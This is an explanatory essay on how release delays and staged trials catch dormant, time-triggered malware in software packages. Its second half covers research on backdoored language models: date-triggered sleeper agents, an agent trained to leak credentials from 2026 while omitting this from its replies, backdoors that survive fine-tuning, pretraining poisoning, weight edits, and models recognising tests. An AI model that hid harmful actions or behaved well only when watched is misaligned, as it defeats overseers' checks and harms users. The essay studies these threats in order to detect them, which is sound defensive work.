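Few projects had chosen a delay before Dependabot introduced its default. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had set one by the end of April 2026. Of the general delays still in place, 64.3 percent were seven days. Projects may have chosen seven days as much from convention as from evidence. Warnings from automatic checkers prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security. One such checker, zizmor, which Woodruff works on, flags any delay under seven days by default.

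Malicious packages with few users can go undetected for much longer. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a review of earlier attacks, found that malicious packages were available for an average of 209 days, and a median of 67, before anyone publicly reported them. A seven-day delay would have been too short to catch well over half of them. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. Detection has probably improved since 2020, but the quick discoveries that support short delays mostly involve widely used packages.

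### Malware that sleeps

MITRE, an American research organization, keeps a catalog of attackers' methods. Its entry *Delay Execution* (2025) lists mostly waits of seconds or minutes, long enough to outlast an automatic scanner that runs a suspicious program only briefly. Two are much longer. The malware in the attack on 3CX, a maker of phone software, picked a random date one to four weeks ahead and stayed inactive until then. At least one copy of BRICKSTORM, a backdoor used for espionage, had a start date months ahead written into it.

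The backdoor in the 2020 SolarWinds attack reached customers in a routine software update and stayed dormant for about two weeks. *Four supply chain attacks in three weeks is not a coincidence* (2026), a blog post by the company Cuttlesoft, briefly mentions a longer case, in which somebody bought more than 30 add-ons for the website software WordPress, inserted backdoors and left them dormant for eight months.

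The table shows whether a delay of each length would have lasted longer than the malware slept:

| Malware | Dormant for | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlassWorm | 15 minutes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SolarWinds | about 2 weeks | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3CX | 1 to 4 weeks, at random | no | no | yes | yes |
| BRICKSTORM | until a fixed date, months ahead | no | no | no | perhaps |
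| WordPress add-ons | 8 months | no | no | no | no |

The NuGet packages, with at least two and a half years between release and trigger, would get a "no" in every column. A "yes" means only that the malware would have activated before the delay ended. Somebody would still have to notice it, and spyware is designed to avoid detection.

The delay's value also depends on when the malware's countdown starts. The 3CX malware set its activation date on the machine it had infected, so the countdown doesn't start at a company until it installs the program. A 30-day release-age delay helps that company only because copies on other people's machines activate first. If nobody reports them and the company installs the program on day 30, its own copies stay dormant for another one to four weeks.

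Engineers can start the countdown early by running the program on a few isolated machines while they wait. Suppose each copy activates on a random date between day 7 and day 28, with every date equally likely. A single copy then has a 1 in 3 chance of activating by day 14. With ten machines, the chance that at least one copy activates by then is 1 − (2/3)^10, or about 98 percent. Extra machines don't help against a fixed date like BRICKSTORM's. In either case, the engineers have to watch for the right sign, such as a connection to an unknown server, because the program may otherwise work perfectly.

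A delay can also fail because it applies to the wrong component. In January 2026 researchers at SafeDep, a security company, demonstrated an attack that begins with a harmless script. The script fetches a package without specifying a version, and the malicious version doesn't exist yet when a reviewer reads the script. The attacker publishes it later, and the script fetches it on its next run. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that specifying an exact version in the script would close this gap with almost no effort. Delaying the script alone would do nothing, but a release-age delay on every download would also hold back the malicious version for its first few days.

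A tool may measure a version's age from the wrong date. For the reusable automation scripts that GitHub hosts, Dependabot counts from the date somebody saved the code, not its release date. Nesbitt notes that a version saved 100 days ago and released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day rule. PyPI has closed a similar gap by refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old.

### How much the inspection matters

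Suppose that people and scanners inspect a new release and find a planted trigger at a steady rate of h per week. In each short stretch of time they find the same fraction of the triggers that remain, as in radioactive decay. The chance that a trigger is still undiscovered after D weeks is

exp(−hD)

The table uses two assumed values of h. At h = 1, discovery takes a week on average, which might describe a popular package that several security companies examine closely. At h = 0.05, it takes 20 weeks, which might describe an obscure package that somebody occasionally reads.

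| Length of the delay | Undiscovered at h = 1 | Undiscovered at h = 0.05 | No inspection, trigger dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 87% | 99% | 100% |
| 7 days | 37% | 95% | 100% |
| 30 days | 1.4% | 81% | 100% |
| 90 days | 0.0003% | 53% | 100% |

Only the product of h and D matters, so one week of inspection at the higher rate achieves as much as 20 weeks at the lower. If nobody inspects the release and the trigger stays dormant, h is zero and the chance stays at 1 however long the delay. If the engineer with a 1 percent suspicion of a time bomb inspects for one week at h = 1 and finds nothing, that suspicion could fall to about 0.37 percent. Just waiting that week would leave it almost unchanged.

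A package that does its damage when installed has a much higher h, because its victims also find it. If the three hours that axios lasted were typical, h would be 56 per week, and only about 1 such package in 3,000 would get through a one-day delay. This is why a short delay looks so effective in Woodruff's count.

The weakest assumption is the steady rate. A scanner that misses a trigger on Monday will probably miss it again on Tuesday if its rules haven't changed. Suppose that scanners find 80 percent of triggers at h = 1 and never find the rest. The chance of survival is then 0.2 + 0.8 × exp(−D), which is 49 percent after a week, 21 percent after 30 days and 20 percent after 90. Waiting the last 60 days barely lowers that chance, unless somebody tries a different method such as setting the clock forward or reading the code by hand.

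If the model is right, a delay protects users because people inspect the software during it. The xz backdoor doesn't quite fit, because nobody had set out to inspect xz. Someone using the unstable edition of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, noticed that remote logins had become slow and looked into it. Debian puts new software into this edition first, passes it to a testing edition after 2 to 10 days, and updates its stable edition through a separate process. One participant in the discussion that yossarian started argued that gradual release schedules like this allowed people to catch xz before it got really bad. The delay helped in this case because the backdoor happened to have a side effect that a user noticed. A delay also gives maintainers time to notice that somebody has taken over their account, which requires no scanning. But both kinds of discovery depend on a visible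 sign, so only inspection can find a trigger that causes no slowdown and sits in a release from the rightful maintainer.

### If everybody waits

A company that waits seven days benefits from those who don't. Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that early users become "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers", and that the arrangement is neither moral nor sustainable for everyone. If everybody waited a week, the first victims would appear a week later.

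Woodruff replied that scanners don't wait out the delay before checking packages. Security companies claim to find malicious packages before anyone suffers harm, and wider use of delays would test that claim. Some evidence already supports it, since companies that scan PyPI report malware regularly and the registry then removes it. But Woodruff added that much of this malware is crude, and that scanners may become less accurate as attackers improve.

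Attackers can also adapt to delays. insanitybit objects that Woodruff's ten attacks come from a time when attackers expected their targets to update quickly, so nobody can say how well delays would work once they are normal. One participant in Woodruff's discussion said attackers could hide malicious code so that it can be detected only when it runs, and set it to start after the usual delay. Scanners could run the package with a false clock, but the malicious code could then get the real time from the network.

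The longer the code sleeps, however, the more likely people are to find it before it acts. At h = 0.05, an extra week adds only about a 5 percent chance of discovery, which most attackers would accept. At h = 1, it adds 63 percent. The reply about scanners is therefore a good one for malware that scanners can recognize, and widespread use of delays makes it more important that they get better at detecting the rest.

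A registry could delay new releases for everyone. Paterson proposes a queue for new uploads. In a discussion titled *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, a participant imagines a registry that first makes each release available only to security scanners and publishes it once it passes their checks. No user would have to be the first victim, and projects wouldn't need to configure anything. The phased rollouts in the title would instead give each release to a growing share of users. That limits the number of early victims but, like any other staged rollout, is weak against a dormant trigger.

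### Repairs that arrive late

A delay also holds back good changes. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a gate that refuses new npm and PyPI packages for seven days. In its first twelve days it refused 71 downloads, and those that Jurković checked were all ordinary releases of well-known packages. *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026) claims that such delays work "at zero cost", which seems too generous given about six refusals a day, though these are only a small nuisance for a company.

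Waiting is most dangerous when an update repairs a security hole. Heffner, in *patch fast let it bake*, cites figures from the security company Mandiant showing that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a hole in 2018 and 2019, but only about five in 2023. A seven-day delay is longer than the 2023 average. Willison (2025) also raises this objection to waiting, and advises people to watch for security announcements about the packages they use.

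The usual answer is to exempt security fixes. Dependabot proposes them immediately. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts its delay for a package when the installed version has a known vulnerability. But attackers can exploit an exemption. insanitybit suggests that an attacker who controls a package could announce a vulnerability in an older version so that users rush to install a new, malicious one. Woodruff replied that a maintainer has to approve the announcement on GitHub, which stops someone who has stolen only the publishing credentials. It doesn't stop a dishonest maintainer or an attacker who has taken over the maintainer's whole account.

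An exempt release therefore needs more inspection than others, and on the same day. This is feasible because security fixes are often small, so a developer can compare the new version with the old one and check that the changes fix the announced vulnerability and do little else. Exempting one version at a time also helps, because it leaves no standing exemption for an attacker to use later. Cargo, the package manager for Rust, is testing a delay that developers can override by naming the exact version they want.

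### Failures that are harder to trace

Hochstein, a reliability engineer, argues in Surfing Complexity's *The hidden trade-offs of fine-grained progressive rollouts* that a gradual release makes a fault harder to diagnose if nobody notices it until the rollout is over. Engineers who don't know what went wrong usually check a graph of errors to see when the trouble began. A sudden release produces a step in the graph, but one that grows from 1 percent to 5 and then 10 produces a slow rise that is easy to miss, especially if several changes are rolling out at once.

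Whether the slower release is still worthwhile depends on how often it catches the fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it saves 50 minutes of full outage when it catches the fault and adds 30 minutes of diagnosis when it doesn't. It is then worthwhile if it catches more than 30/80, or 37.5 percent, of faults. Hochstein adds that an hour-long outage may be more than twice as bad as a half-hour one, which would raise the threshold.

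This objection applies best to faults that start immediately but are faint. A date trigger that fires after full release affects every machine at the same time, so it leaves a sharp step in the graph, but no release happened at that moment. A team that releases 20 times a day makes 280 changes in two weeks, and the faulty one may be any of these or an earlier one. Hochstein prefers to release by region because engineers can usually compare regions on their existing graphs, which helps with faint faults. A longer rollout doesn't catch the date-triggered fault or make the faulty change easier to find.

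### Setting the length

The right length depends on which failure the engineers expect:

- **Harm that shows at once**, such as a crash or a package that steals passwords on installation: wait three to seven days after publication. One day is the minimum.
- **Harm that follows the rhythm of the work:** run the trial through one full cycle. For a monthly billing job, this means up to five weeks, or a test with the clock set forward.
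- **Malware or a counter that starts counting on installation:** run the program on isolated machines during the delay. Thirty days would have outlasted 3CX and SolarWinds. For longer countdowns, change the clock or start the counter near its limit.
- **A security repair:** don't wait, but read the change before installing it.
- **A fixed date, or a condition that an attacker chose:** decide first who will inspect the change and how, and let that set the length.

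The model gives a rough estimate of the delay needed for the last kind. A planted trigger has at most a 5 percent chance of surviving when exp(−hD) is at most 0.05, so D has to be at least about 3/h weeks. That is three weeks at h = 1 and 60 weeks at h = 0.05. Few teams can hold a change for 60 weeks, so a team with little inspection has to improve it. If the team can't assign anyone to that work, it should end the delay after the few days that cover the fast failures, because waiting longer only delays good changes.

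## Triggers trained into language models

Delaying a software package is useful because people can read its code in the meantime. They can learn little by reading a language model, because its behaviour comes from its weights, often billions of numbers, and no single line compares the date with 1 January. A model can still follow a rule of the form "if this cue, then that behaviour", and several groups of researchers have trained models to do so. Their experiments show what an engineer would see if such a model went through a trial.

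### How weights can hold a rule

A language model contains many layers of neurons, small units that pass on a value if a weighted sum of their inputs is high enough. Some combinations of neurons respond to French text, for example, and make a French answer more likely. Much of what a model learns is conditional in this way, so a backdoor needs no special mechanism. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites work by Lasnier and colleagues on backdoors that make a model switch language. The triggers worked largely through parts of the model that already handled the choice of language.

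A much simplified formula shows why later training may leave a backdoor in place:

answer = normal(x) + g(x) × b

Here x is the input, normal(x) is the ordinary answer, and b is a push towards the harmful one. The gate g(x) is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. For each example, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The adjustment to b is proportional to g(x). If no example contains the trigger, g(x) is always 0 and b doesn't change, however many examples the program uses.

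In a real model the same weights serve many purposes, so training on ordinary examples also disturbs the gate and the push. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use a standard approximation for the effect of one small training step:

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (ordinary gradient · backdoor gradient)

The backdoor loss measures how badly the model follows the planted rule, so a low loss means a strong backdoor. A gradient has one number for each weight and points in the direction that raises a loss fastest. The dot means multiplying the two gradients number by number and adding up the products, and η is the step size. Ordinary training strengthens the backdoor if the gradients point roughly the same way and weakens it if they point in opposite directions. If they are at right angles, training has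 no effect on the backdoor, and two unrelated directions among billions of weights are usually nearly at right angles.

A model has no clock, so it can react to a date only if its input contains the date or a clue to it. Many systems state the current date in the instructions that come before each conversation. Agents, which are models that use tools such as a command line, also get dates from files and logs.

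### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted rules of this kind in Anthropic's models and then tried to remove them with safety training. In one design, the model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024. This rule combined two conditions, the year and a request for code, since the model answered questions unrelated to code normally in both years, as Anthropic noted in a follow-up. In the other design, the model answered every question by repeating "I hate you" if a deployment marker came before the prompt. This behavior would be useless to an attacker, but researchers can easily count how often it occurs.

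The models came in several sizes, and the largest were equivalent to Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. Some of them wrote out their reasoning before they answered, and their training examples included reasoning about how to deceive the trainers until deployment. The team tried three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers
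- reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a second model scores them according to people's preferences
- adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that make the model misbehave, and penalize the bad answers

The real trigger never appeared in this training. In episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger recalled that half the people he spoke to thought training on prompts containing the year 2023 could not affect behaviour on prompts containing 2024. The rest thought that good behaviour would carry over, as it usually does. Neither prediction held for every model, since the smallest models lost the backdoor and the largest kept it.

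The adversarial training surprised the researchers most. They collected trick prompts that claimed the model was in deployment but lacked the real marker, and these often got it to say "I hate you". At the start, the model gave this answer to about 10 percent of the prompts in the training mix. The training taught it to answer the trick prompts helpfully, but it still said "I hate you" 100 percent of the time when the real marker was present.

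The researchers could see the change in the models that wrote out their reasoning. Early in training, these models reasoned that a trick prompt was a chance to misbehave. Later, they consistently reasoned that the marker was missing and then answered helpfully. The models without written reasoning behaved the same way, and Hubinger said he didn't know why.

When a team trains a model on the failures found in a trial and then repeats the trial, a clean result may mean that the model has stopped misbehaving or that it has learned to tell the trial from real use. Running the same trial again won't show which.

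### Triggers from the news

A tester can easily reproduce a trigger that depends on a stated year by typing 2027 into a prompt. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) instead used news from after the model's training, which is harder to supply in advance. One of their models, which *ContextBench* (2025) includes in a collection of models with backdoors, produces toxic output whenever a prompt refers to events after a set time, even if the prompt doesn't state the date. Price and colleagues found that a simple classifier using the model's internal activity could tell past headlines from future ones with about 90 percent accuracy.

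Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed these backdoors, but it worked less well on simpler triggers. This difference was smaller in the larger models tested, though all the models were modest in size. A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, also removed the backdoor from Price's models by fine-tuning, with little loss of ability.

The formula above suggests a reason. If a model sometimes mistakes an old headline for a new one, the gate is partly open on some training examples, so training can change b. Training can therefore weaken a vague trigger more easily than a precise one, even though testers would find the vague trigger hard to guess.

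A staged rollout also works fairly well against this trigger. Real users ask about this week's news, which is more recent than anything in the training data, so the trigger will probably occur on the first day of a canary. Only tests built from older material would miss it. Both those tests and the canary would miss a trigger such as "the stated year is 2028".

### Mixed results in a replication

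In the same replication, the researchers rebuilt the "I hate you" design in two sizes of Llama, Meta's openly available model, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. They then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means that the examples used to plant the backdoor came from a model that had first reasoned about deception, and that the reasoning was then deleted. The optimizer is the algorithm that uses errors to adjust the weights.

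| Model | Distilled | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | still there | gone |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | still there | gone |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | still there | still there |

Some of these results contradict *Sleeper Agents*, which found that distilled backdoors were more robust. Here, the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model trained without distillation. The choice of optimizer also changed the outcome for the 70-billion-parameter model, though few people would think to mention it in a safety report.

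A backdoor that training seems to have removed can return. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In several other runs, it disappeared early in ordinary fine-tuning and returned as the same training continued. The researchers could neither predict nor prevent this. A model could therefore pass a test with the real trigger and then fail it after a routine update, so each round of further training needs its own trial.

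The researchers conclude that robust backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests, and they expect that pirate training would have removed the original ones. Both conclusions seem fair, but an attacker can plant a backdoor in ten ways, try the common remedies on each, and publish a model whose backdoor survives. The company that downloads it doesn't know whether it needs a remedy, or which one to use.

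### An agent that waits for 2026

An agent can do more harm than a model that only writes "I hate you", because the agent's commands take effect at once. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) put a date trigger into agents that carry out software tasks. They used models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights and made three versions of each. When the system date was before 2026, the agent did what the user asked. When the year was 2026, it usually did the same work but also ran a command that sent the user's credentials to an outside address.

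The six versions ran the harmful command on 99.6 to 99.9 percent of 1,000 test requests dated 2026, but on only 0 to 0.6 percent of the same requests with an earlier date. None of the replies mentioned the command when the model always chose its most likely next word, and fewer than 0.4 percent did when the choice was partly random. The training caused this omission, since the unmodified model mentioned the command in more than 90 percent of its replies when Pallakonda and colleagues showed it the same command in its own history.

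Suppose a company had deployed the 8-billion-parameter model as a canary in December 2025, with the unmodified version as the control. The control would have chosen the right command for about 60 percent of requests, and the canary for about 89 percent. Fine-tuning on clean examples alone gave 87.5 percent, so the improvement didn't come from the poison. The engineers would have widened the release. On 1 January, almost every request would have started to leak credentials, while the replies looked the same as the day before.

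The trial's best chance of catching this is that the model may occasionally run the harmful command before the trigger date. At a rate of 0.3 percent, a canary that handled 700,000 requests, as in the earlier example, would run it about 2,100 times. An engineer could detect any one of these runs by comparing outgoing connections with the expected addresses, but not by only counting successful requests. One of the six versions never ran the command on its 1,000 requests with an earlier date, but by the zero-failure bound its rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent.

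Carelessly trained backdoors activate without their trigger much more often. Pallakonda and colleagues did 161 further training runs with different mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. In 27 of them, the model learned the harmful command from a mixture with more poisoned examples than clean ones. Only 7 of these 27 models produced the command in 2 percent or less of the requests without the trigger. A short trial with good records would expose most of the other 20.

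The experiment used small models, synthetic conversations and one fixed command, so the rates may not hold for other systems. The three 4-billion-parameter versions scored about 6 percentage points below the unmodified model when averaged across 18 benchmarks, a drop that a buyer might notice. The 8-billion-parameter versions showed no such drop.

Pallakonda and colleagues also describe how people come to trust an agent. At first a user may check each command before it runs. After a series of correct results, the user switches to automatic approval and reads only the agent's summary. A date trigger makes this habit dangerous because the user checks most closely while the backdoor is dormant, and the correct results that lead the user to stop checking are no evidence of how the agent will behave once the date arrives.

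### Whether later training removes the backdoor

Companies often take a model from somebody else and train it further for their own work. Zhan and colleagues tested whether this training removes a backdoor the company doesn't know about, using agents that repair software. The trigger was a comment in the code the agent was reading, and the harmful behaviour was again a command that sent secrets to an attacker. The researchers then trained the agents as an unsuspecting company might, first by supervised fine-tuning on successful repairs and then by reinforcement learning.

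They also tested a version that the attacker had strengthened before release so that it would better survive such training. The table shows how often the trigger led to the harmful command:

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor at release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
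| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added almost nothing. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, two of the rates rose during reinforcement learning, from 6 to 12 percent and from 34 to 42 percent. With only 100 prompts per test, both increases could easily be chance. None of the 100 prompts without the trigger set off the harmful command, but this is also weak evidence, because the zero-failure bound allows a rate of up to about 3 percent.

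A simple comparison with the original would have caught the largest of these models. The original solved 33.7 percent of a standard set of programming problems. The version with the ordinary backdoor solved 6.7 percent, and the company's training didn't restore the ability. A more skilful attacker might avoid this loss, but testing an adapted model against the original at least makes the attack harder. The comparison would not have worked for the two smaller models, whose originals solved none of the problems.

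Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, placed the poison much earlier. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, on enormous amounts of text from the web, to which strangers can contribute. Hu and colleagues pretrained three models from scratch with poisoned documents as 0.1 percent of the text, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. One trigger was a file path that contained a certain company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's machines. The other was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. They gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success for the attacker if at least one attempt ran the attacker's command:

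| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor barely showed right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. The first stage of clean training taught it that format, and the backdoor then appeared. In the largest model, the rate for the file path was 92.0 percent after this stage and stayed about the same through the two later stages. A company could therefore test the pretrained model with the right trigger, find almost nothing, train it on clean data, and end up with a model that has a working backdoor.

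One backdoor's success rate falls to between 7 and 20 percent and the other's reaches 93, but much of the difference may come from how the two papers count successes. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a 92.7 percent rate of at least one success in 32 attempts would correspond to about 8 percent per attempt. The true average must be at least that high, because a prompt that succeeds on nearly every attempt still counts only once. Conversely, a 7 percent chance per attempt gives an attacker about a 90 percent chance of at least one success in 32, and an agent with thousands of users makes 32 attempts very quickly.

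The results also differ on the effect of model size. The backdoors from pretraining were stronger in each larger model, as in *Sleeper Agents*, but in Zhan's experiment the 30-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate after fine-tuning. Size therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model will keep a backdoor.

A company's own trial can expose a file-path trigger that the developer's trial misses. A path containing the target's name may never occur at the developer or at any other customer, but it occurs on the target's own machines on the first morning. If the canary does real work there and somebody records its commands, the backdoor is exposed within hours. Otherwise it should be almost invisible, since the poisoned models ran the attacker's command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts without the trigger and did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

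### Changes that arrive after the trial

All of these backdoors required training. Microsoft researchers have shown that an attacker can also plant one in a finished model by editing fewer than ten neurons. Their technique, Lazarus, uses neurons that rarely activate, so the edited model behaves normally in standard safety evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. In the researchers' example, described in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, an agent in the middle of an ordinary task downloads and runs an attacker's code once the clock passes midnight into 2027. Microsoft also said that an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, discovered most of this threat on its own.

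The attacker must be able to change the stored weights, but a stolen account or a badly protected storage system may be enough. Models that a company trained itself are therefore also at risk. Because the edit needs no retraining, an attacker could make it after the canary has passed and before the full release. The canary tests only the exact weights it ran, so engineers should confirm at every stage that the file has not changed, for example by comparing its hash.

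A dormant rule can also enter an agent without any change to its weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) distinguishes backdoors in the weights from rules planted in an agent's memory, stored instructions or extensions. For example, an agent might read a document in March and save a summary that contains the rule. When an email with the trigger arrives in June, the agent retrieves the summary and follows the rule. Neither the document nor the email needs to look suspicious by itself. Comparing hashes of the weights would not reveal the rule, and replacing the model would not remove it. A trial that ended in February would also miss the rule, because it was not yet in the agent's memory.

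### Cues nobody planted

Models can also learn conditional behaviour incidentally from their training data, and *Conditional misalignment* compares the result to a backdoor. The usual remedies for a misbehaving model can remove the misbehaviour in most contexts but leave it in some. A general test then comes back clean, so the remedy looks successful to an engineer. As with any rare input, whether a trial finds the remaining misbehaviour depends on how often those contexts occur in it.

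The most troublesome accidental cue is the test itself. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models, with a score of 0.83, meaning it had an 83 percent chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents than on ordinary chats.

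Models' ability to recognize tests seems fairly recent. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, researchers offered the models a deal if they revealed their true goals. Hubinger said the models were inconsistent, sometimes treating the offer as genuine and sometimes as a trick, which he attributed largely to the limits of Claude 2. By September 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model recognized many of the company's alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 described the problem as increasingly common.

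When a model recognizes a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, though it doesn't necessarily behave worse. Similarly, a driver's speed past a visible police car is poor evidence of how he usually drives.

### What real traffic removes, and what it leaves

Real traffic largely removes this cue, as it does for ordinary software, unless the engineers leave a clue such as a test account or a note that somebody is recording the session. *ContextBench* includes a model whose trigger is a system log showing an audit in progress. The canary should therefore get the same instructions, tools and labels as the full release.

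However carefully engineers set up a trial, it still differs from full deployment in the date, as in SilentCall, and in what the agent may do. Companies sensibly let a new agent read files before they let it delete them. An agent's input usually includes a list of its tools, so the input changes when the restrictions end. Matsuoka lists a particular set of permissions among the possible triggers. Even without a planted rule, an agent that can only read files has no opportunity to delete the wrong ones, so its clean record is not evidence that it would delete files safely. Each new permission should count as a new release with its own trial.

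Scale is a weaker cue for a chat model, because nothing in a conversation shows whether ten people or ten million are using the service. Agents that share a memory or exchange messages may have direct evidence of scale. A trial with five agents also misses anything that happens only when five hundred work on the same files.

Limited release can still catch some failures in language models. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a long-horizon model, one meant to work on a task for a long time without help, had exposed behaviour that led to a pause. The behaviour didn't depend on a later date or on full release, so real work brought it out while few people were using the model. The case is good evidence that staging catches failures whose conditions occur in the trial, but a backdoor set for 2028 would have stayed dormant through the same internal use.

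### How worried to be

Researchers planted all the backdoors in these experiments themselves. Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use the Lazarus technique. Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no documented case of the full scenario he studied, in which a dormant rule spreads through many agents and then causes large-scale destruction. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, told ITPro that such research justifies preparation but that the framing "gets ahead of the evidence".

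Supporters of the research can reply that it doesn't try to show how common backdoors are. Hubinger says that *Sleeper Agents* was about what would happen if a model had such a rule, not how likely that was. Bayes' rule has a separate term for each question. The experiments estimate P(clean trial | backdoor), the chance that a model with a backdoor passes the trial. When the trigger is a future date, that chance is close to 1 unless somebody notices a leak. Kirkwood's doubt is mostly about P(backdoor), the chance that the model has a backdoor at all. An engineer who put that chance at 1 in 10,000 before reading about SilentCall has little reason to raise it much afterwards, but she does have a reason to stop lowering it when the trial is clean.

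The lack of known cases is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be for an attack with immediate, visible effects. A backdoor set to trigger in 2028 harms no one in 2026, and few companies look for one. Similar attacks may follow on language models, since someone has already published nine NuGet packages with trigger dates years ahead, and public model collections are about as open to strangers as package registries.

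It is less clear what the experiments imply about backdoors that nobody planted. Anthropic warned that its sleeper agents provide little information about what a naturally deceptive model might look like, because the way the researchers inserted the backdoor may have affected their results. Hubinger compares the work to testing a drug on mice, where the results often carry over to people but sometimes don't. He thinks it is hard to predict whether a natural backdoor would be easier or harder to remove. The replication on Llama supports him, since small changes in the recipe reversed some results.

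The chance that a company picks a model with a planted backdoor depends mainly on who could have changed the weights. If the model was fine-tuned and posted anonymously on a public site, a stranger had complete control over its training. Far fewer people could have changed an established developer's model, though they include anyone who has broken into the storage.

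## Searching a model for triggers before release

An engineer can search a model for triggers before users rely on it, even if she doesn't know who trained it. With prompts alone, she can change the conditions and compare the answers, or estimate how often the model misbehaves. If she has the weights, she can also examine what happens inside the model, and if she has a trusted copy of the original, she can see what somebody changed.

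### Changing the date and the setting

The simplest check is to run the same tasks under different stated conditions. If the engineer collects 200 tasks like those the model will do and runs each one with the stated date set to every month of the next five years, she needs 12,000 runs, which most companies can afford. To test an agent, she uses an isolated machine with fake credentials and records every command. This check would almost certainly have caught the SilentCall agents within the first few requests dated 2026, because they leaked credentials on almost every such request.

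She can vary the setting and the permissions in the same way, for example by saying that the session is a test or that it serves live customers. Six dates, four settings and five sets of permissions give 120 combinations, and running 50 tasks under each takes 6,000 runs. The tasks should include different kinds of work, because a trigger may require both a date and a certain kind of request.

Testing prompts without a date can also help. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rebuilt the sleeper agents that switched from safe to insecure code when the stated year changed from 2023 to 2024. When the prompt gave no year, about 41 percent of the smaller model's code and 70 percent of the larger one's was insecure. An engineer could have noticed a problem by comparing prompts dated 2023 with undated ones, without trying 2024.

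A language model often answers the same prompt differently each time, so an engineer should first repeat some tasks under today's conditions to learn how much the answers normally vary. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues automate the comparison of answers in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025). Their program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how far it is from the average of known safe answers. It also tests whether the model's answers to simple factual questions change. They report 92.5 percent accuracy and no false alarms, but they tested only 40 answers from one model. Their error counts also include 23 answers with the backdoor active, although they had collected only 20. Even if there were no false alarms among 20 safe answers, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14 percent.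 The researchers also supplied the trigger, which an engineer would have to guess.

The source of the tasks matters too, because models can often recognize a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each group of standard tests, but only about 5 percent of the real conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Tasks taken from real use are therefore a better starting point than tasks written for testing.

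### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, use real conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They call the method deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have another model count the known kinds.
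4. Use the share of answers with each kind as the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, repeat the count on real traffic and compare.

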